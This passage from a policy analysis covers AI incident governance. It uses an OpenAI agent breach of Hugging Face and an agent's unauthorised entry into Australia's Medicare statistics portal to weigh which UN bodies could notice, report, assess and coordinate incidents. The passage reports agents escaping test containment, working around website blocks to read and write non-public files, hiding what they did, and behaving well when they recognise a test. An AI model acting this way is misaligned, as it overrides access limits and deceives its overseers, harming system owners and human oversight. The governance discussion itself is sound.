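The Panel accepted two readings of the Hugging Face breach, and called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards, put the models in an environment that failed to contain them, and continued the test after an alert. Küsters argues that the danger lies in the freedom to act that people gave the model, not in the model itself. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and argues that some 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI".

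National rules could fix much of this without the UN's help. A government could require companies to isolate dangerous tests, have outsiders check the isolation, and stop a test when an alarm goes off. Together, the United States and China could cover nearly all the leading developers. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government had evaluated the GPT-5.6 family, which was involved in the breach, before approving its broad release. But the breach happened during a company's own testing and partly involved an unreleased model, so checks before public release could easily have missed the danger. A national law could close that gap by covering internal tests.

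The other reading is that better security would only postpone the problem. The Scientific Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Safeguards that work today might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, also saw the incident as an illustration of the real-world risks of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend.

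The House of Lords Library had noted that experts disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk, partly because nobody knew whether AI systems would use an ability to undermine human control. The breach makes it harder to argue that AI systems would never use such an ability outside a laboratory, though it does not settle the disagreement.

More evidence could help to separate the two readings:

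| Evidence | If neglected security is the main cause | If the agents' goals are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same test with sound isolation and normal safeguards | Agents stay within the rules | Agents keep looking for a way out |
| Records of the agents' reasoning | They show no awareness of breaking a rule | They recognise the rule, break it and hide the fact |
| Other developers' tests | Escapes happen mainly where security is poor | Agents attempt them even where security is good |
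| Later models | The same protections keep working | Each generation defeats protections that held the last |

Most of this evidence belongs to the companies. Executives at other AI firms pressed OpenAI to explain the breach, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a report once it had finished its review. It also invited three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to their statement, reproduced in Pacifici's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more access than outsiders usually get, but they depended on OpenAI's invitation. The records of the agents' reasoning also need careful handling, because a model's written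 reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour.

Even knowing the cause for certain would not settle whether the problem needs an international body. Chernobyl began with failures at one plant in one country, and governments still agreed to warn one another about accidents. On the other hand, a few national regulators might be able to manage AI agents with unwanted goals if nearly all the developers were in their countries.

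How far the harm can spread and who can stop it matter more for an international body. The breach clearly spread from one organisation to others, but it is weaker evidence that harm can cross borders, since OpenAI, Hugging Face and Modal Labs all have their headquarters in the United States. The Scientific Panel wrote only that a local failure "could" spread across national boundaries. But developers all over the world download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who tampered with those models could have harmed people in many countries within hours.

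### What an agency could do about the risk

Supporters of an agency have to show both that the risk is serious and that an agency would reduce it. Evidence from 2026 that models may recognise a test and behave well until it is over makes the danger look greater, but it also weakens the case for verification. If models can do this, an international inspector could not rely on a model that passed, at least until researchers develop better tests. The Scientific Panel also found little evidence of how well existing governance measures worked in practice.

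Incident reporting deals with what a system has already done, so it does not have this weakness. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, observed that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high risks partly through reporting and independent scrutiny, though she thought such practices might not be enough for more capable agents.

OpenAI received its alert 19 days before Hugging Face announced the attack. A duty to report that alert might have led other companies to check their systems earlier. But the staff who saw it did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it either. A useful reporting rule would have to cover any sign that an agent was acting outside its test, even if the people on duty thought it was minor.

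## Whether the existing UN bodies can handle an AI incident

The Advisory Body expected a panel, a dialogue and a small office to keep AI risks from taking the world by surprise. When an AI incident occurs, someone has to notice it, notify other states that may be at risk, assess how serious it is and coordinate a response. A UN body has a clear mandate for only one of these steps, assessment. A minor incident in Australia in June 2026 is a good test of the other three because the government has published an unusual amount about who knew what, and when.

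### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI's research team had assigned an internal model, working as an agent, to research public spending on medicine. Websites repeatedly blocked the model, and it found a way around the blocks. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), it entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

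The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Anyone could send instructions through the portal's public reporting page without a password, and the server would carry them out.

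The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the files held aggregated statistics and the agent had not accessed any individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The delay was much more serious than the damage. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
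|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the mailbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the national cyber security centre | 88 |
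| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days and the Australian government for the next nine. The company had sent its email to an address for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

### Which UN body could do what

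The table sets out the closest thing the UN has to a responsible body for each step.

| Step | Closest UN body | Speed under its own rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the incident | Scientific Panel, through existing research | One report a year, plus briefs | Access to companies' records |
| Notify other states | None for AI | No deadline | An office with orders to receive reports and pass them on |
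| Assess the incident | Scientific Panel | Whenever it decides to write a brief | A procedure for urgent cases and a right to evidence |
| Coordinate a response | Security Council, for threats to peace | Can meet within hours | Anyone responsible for smaller emergencies |

The Global Dialogue could discuss any of these steps but would rarely be in session when needed. It met on 6 and 7 July, after the breach but before OpenAI's first known record of it, and next meets in May 2027.

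### Noticing the incident

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. Services Australia, which owned the server, apparently learned of it from OpenAI's email. The Scientific Panel had even less chance of noticing, because it assesses existing research and there was none about this incident. A UN body with far more staff would have had the same problem without access to OpenAI's records.

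The OECD's incident work does not fill this gap. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources around the world, according to the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection. The monitor can therefore only record an incident after the press has reported it. In the Medicare case, the press could hardly have done so before late September, when the Australian government already knew.

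The AI Incident Database now lists the breach under 18 June 2026. That date suits researchers who count incidents, but it makes the breach appear to have entered the public record three months earlier than it did. The OECD's common reporting format, which has 29 criteria, is more useful for an emergency system. If OpenAI, Services Australia and a UN office all used it, nobody would have to work out whether their three descriptions referred to the same event, but the format itself does not oblige anyone to use it.

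Companies will therefore notice many of these incidents first, and the UN will depend on someone to report them. Relying on reports is not a great weakness in itself. The IAEA also relies on governments to report nuclear accidents, but those governments have a legal duty to do so.

### Notifying other states

Nobody had a duty to tell the UN about the Medicare breach. OpenAI could have done so from 12 August and the Australian government from September, but no UN office had instructions to receive the report. ODET, the Secretariat's technology office, would have been the natural place to send it, since it advises the UN's leaders and acts as a contact point. It could have told the Secretary-General and perhaps the Panel's co-chairs, but it had no procedure for warning the other 192 member states and no authority to ask OpenAI for details.

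The UN has one channel that might have helped, a directory of national contact points that governments have been able to use since 2024 to reach one another directly about serious cyber incidents. Joining is voluntary, and the office that maintains the directory does not collect reports or look for patterns in them. Australia could have used it to warn other participating governments, but only if Australian officials saw the breach as a serious cyber incident, and for the first few days they did not.

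Albanese happened to be in New York for the General Assembly's week of speeches when he made the breach public. He addressed the Assembly the next day, as AAP reported in The Queenslander's *‘Only do it together’* (2026), and called on countries to work together on AI and other challenges, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). That week is an excellent time for a prime minister to warn every government at once, but it comes only once a year.

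The Advisory Body's proposal would probably not have covered this case. The Body wanted governments to share incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" their agencies' capacity to respond, and Australian agencies dealt with the server themselves. The breach arguably did stretch them, since the prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind. But a government would have to interpret the threshold generously to report a breach whose effects it had called minor.

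A warning would still have helped other governments, which could have searched their own server records from June for signs of the same agent or asked OpenAI whether its review had found anything in their countries. Incidents elsewhere were a realistic concern. The PM&C review refers to later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable incidents outside Australia, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. The escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues designed would probably have led to at least an alert, because the breach exposed a weakness that others might share.

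### How long the law gives companies

Governments already require faster notice than Australia received, but only to themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the EU, California and New York. The Paypers, a news site, also gives California's ordinary deadline and the date New York's law takes effect.

| Rules | Deadline for the developer | Who receives the report |
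|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU authorities |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | State government |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State government |

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show by other means that it meets the binding duties in the AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

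These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach, almost twice California's ordinary limit and nearly six times the EU's limit for cybersecurity breaches. However, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would have been within the rules, because the deadlines would not yet have started. To make companies discover incidents sooner, a law would have to require them to monitor their agents while they are running.

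These rules also probably did not cover the breach. An internal model caused it, nobody was hurt, and California's law covers even the theft of a model only if it has led to harm.

Even if the rules had applied, OpenAI could have reported to the EU and California on time without informing Australia. Zhang and colleagues describe no duty in any of the three sets of rules to pass a report on to the country where the harm occurred, to other governments or to the UN. An official in California might choose to call a colleague in Australia, but Australia would then depend on that official's goodwill and contacts.

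The Australian government is responding with its own rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that it has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. The government may also require AI companies to notify it rapidly of incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

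This approach will probably work for Australia, which is a rich market that AI companies want to stay in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company also conceded it should have done more to notify the government promptly. Samoa could pass the same law, but a company would have much less to lose by ignoring it. If many countries passed their own laws, companies would also face dozens of different deadlines, forms and definitions. A single UN contact point for reporting incidents that affect foreign countries would be simpler for companies and fairer to small states.

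Confidentiality would be harder to arrange. The Australian review suggests protections for developers that report incidents and near misses, modeled on existing rules that limit how the government may use information companies share about cyberattacks. But an Australian law cannot stop another government from using a forwarded report against the developer that filed it. A UN channel would therefore need an agreement on how recipients may use the reports, or it would have to remove names and sensitive details before forwarding the reports.

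### Assessing the incident

The UN is currently best at assessment. The Scientific Panel published its brief on AI agents by 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken into its servers. That is quick for scientific advice, though slow compared with a 72-hour deadline. The comparison is a little unfair because a company can write "our agent entered your server on 19 June" in a minute, while a group of scientists has to examine the evidence and agree on what it means.

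The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also worked fast. It says its members first met in person in Madrid in April, and they released their preliminary report on 1 July.

The Panel published its brief three days before Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, so it presumably did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The breach was relevant to the brief because the agent in Australia was doing ordinary research and nobody had asked it to break into anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so their attack is less surprising. The agent in Australia also lacked the usual safeguards, so the case does not settle whether poor security or the agents' own goals are the main problem, but it is evidence that agents can turn to hacking even when their task has nothing to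 do with it. If OpenAI had told the Panel on 12 August, the scientists would have had 40 days to take the breach into account.

The Panel could avoid some of the delay under the present rules. General Assembly resolution 79/325 allows it to set up working groups "as needed" and to consult outside experts informally. The Panel could use these powers to form a small standing group for incidents, whose members agree to look at any urgent case within days and publish a short note on what is known. The Panel's first brief set a precedent for publishing outside the annual report.

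The working group would still have no right to evidence. It could ask OpenAI or the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that helped to investigate, but neither would have to answer. The prime minister's department had a great advantage because it could work directly with the agencies involved. Albanese announced its review on 24 September and published the recommendations on 10 November, 47 days later.

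An international assessor would have the advantage of seeing cases from many countries. Services Australia received an email about a "security vulnerability" and at first treated it much like any other. The PM&C review found that officials did not consider the incident's wider implications early on because they were unsure whether it was new. An assessor that already had reports of similar break-ins could have told them within a day that this one was part of a pattern.

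### Coordinating a response

By the time Australia heard about the breach, little was left to coordinate. OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access. Services Australia had its own security staff and a 24-hour operations centre, so a UN official could not have repaired the server any faster. At most, the UN could have asked OpenAI which other governments its agents had affected and made sure that each received a proper warning.

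The gap would be larger in a more dangerous incident. Suppose an AI agent disabled hospital systems in several small island states and was still spreading. ITU trains national incident response teams and ODET has six regular posts, but neither keeps a team of AI specialists on call. Each country would have to ask for help from the company, its home government, or a friendly state with a good cyber agency.

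In an extreme case, the Secretary-General could use Article 99 of the UN Charter, which allows him to bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council can meet at very short notice and make decisions that bind every member state. However, the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading models, both have a veto. The Council also has no engineers to send, and some disasters, such as a disabled hospital network, might not count as threats to peace.

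Some countries are further along in their preparations. China's emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. A separate Chinese guide for providers of generative AI divides security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Someone at the UN would have to match these levels with the scales other governments use before two countries could agree on how severe an incident was. The OECD's format could help, but the matching would have to be done before an emergency.

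### Whether the UN should only assess and convene

One defence of the current arrangement is that the UN only needs to supply a trusted assessment and a place to talk. National agencies have the engineers, legal powers and secure networks to do the rest, and companies can switch off their own models. This arrangement would save money and keep the UN and national cyber agencies from competing over who is in charge. It would also be easier for the United States to accept than a global emergency service.

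The Medicare breach supports this view as far as the response is concerned. After OpenAI reported the weakness, Australian staff confirmed and investigated it without help from the UN. A team of experts in New York or Geneva would have added very little.

But the division of labour assumes that every country belongs to some group that will warn it and has someone at home who can act on the warning. The governments of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives the Advisory Body examined would tend to hear last, from the news or from a company that happened to contact them. Membership of such groups does not protect a country when the company tells nobody. Australia belongs to the OECD and has an AI Safety Institute, and it still did not hear for 83 days. Once it knew, it could easily have warned its close partners in private, but a government with no such ties would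 have had to wait for the press conference.

National responders are also scarce. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report, whose contributors included Wendy Hall of the Advisory Body, also found clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border exchanges of information and exercises. The 24 countries are not a random sample, and public information may miss secret arrangements, but the countries left out are unlikely to be better prepared on average.

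So the defence is persuasive for response but weak for notification. Passing on a warning requires an address that companies and governments know, a person who reads what arrives there, and a rule about who else should see it. It takes very little technical skill, and no inspectors or control over anybody's models. The Australian mailbox shows why it matters that someone reads the messages. At the rate of OpenAI's disclosures in 2026, a few people could manage the work, although the number of reports could rise quickly once more developers took part.

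Regulators who already receive incident reports could supply much of the information. The General Assembly could ask member states to forward to ODET any report that concerns another country, with trade secrets removed, and ask ODET to send it to the governments affected. The request would not be binding, and American regulators might well ignore it. Even then, OpenAI or Australia could have reported to ODET voluntarily, and a government outside the smaller groups could have asked ODET whether an agent had been in its systems too.
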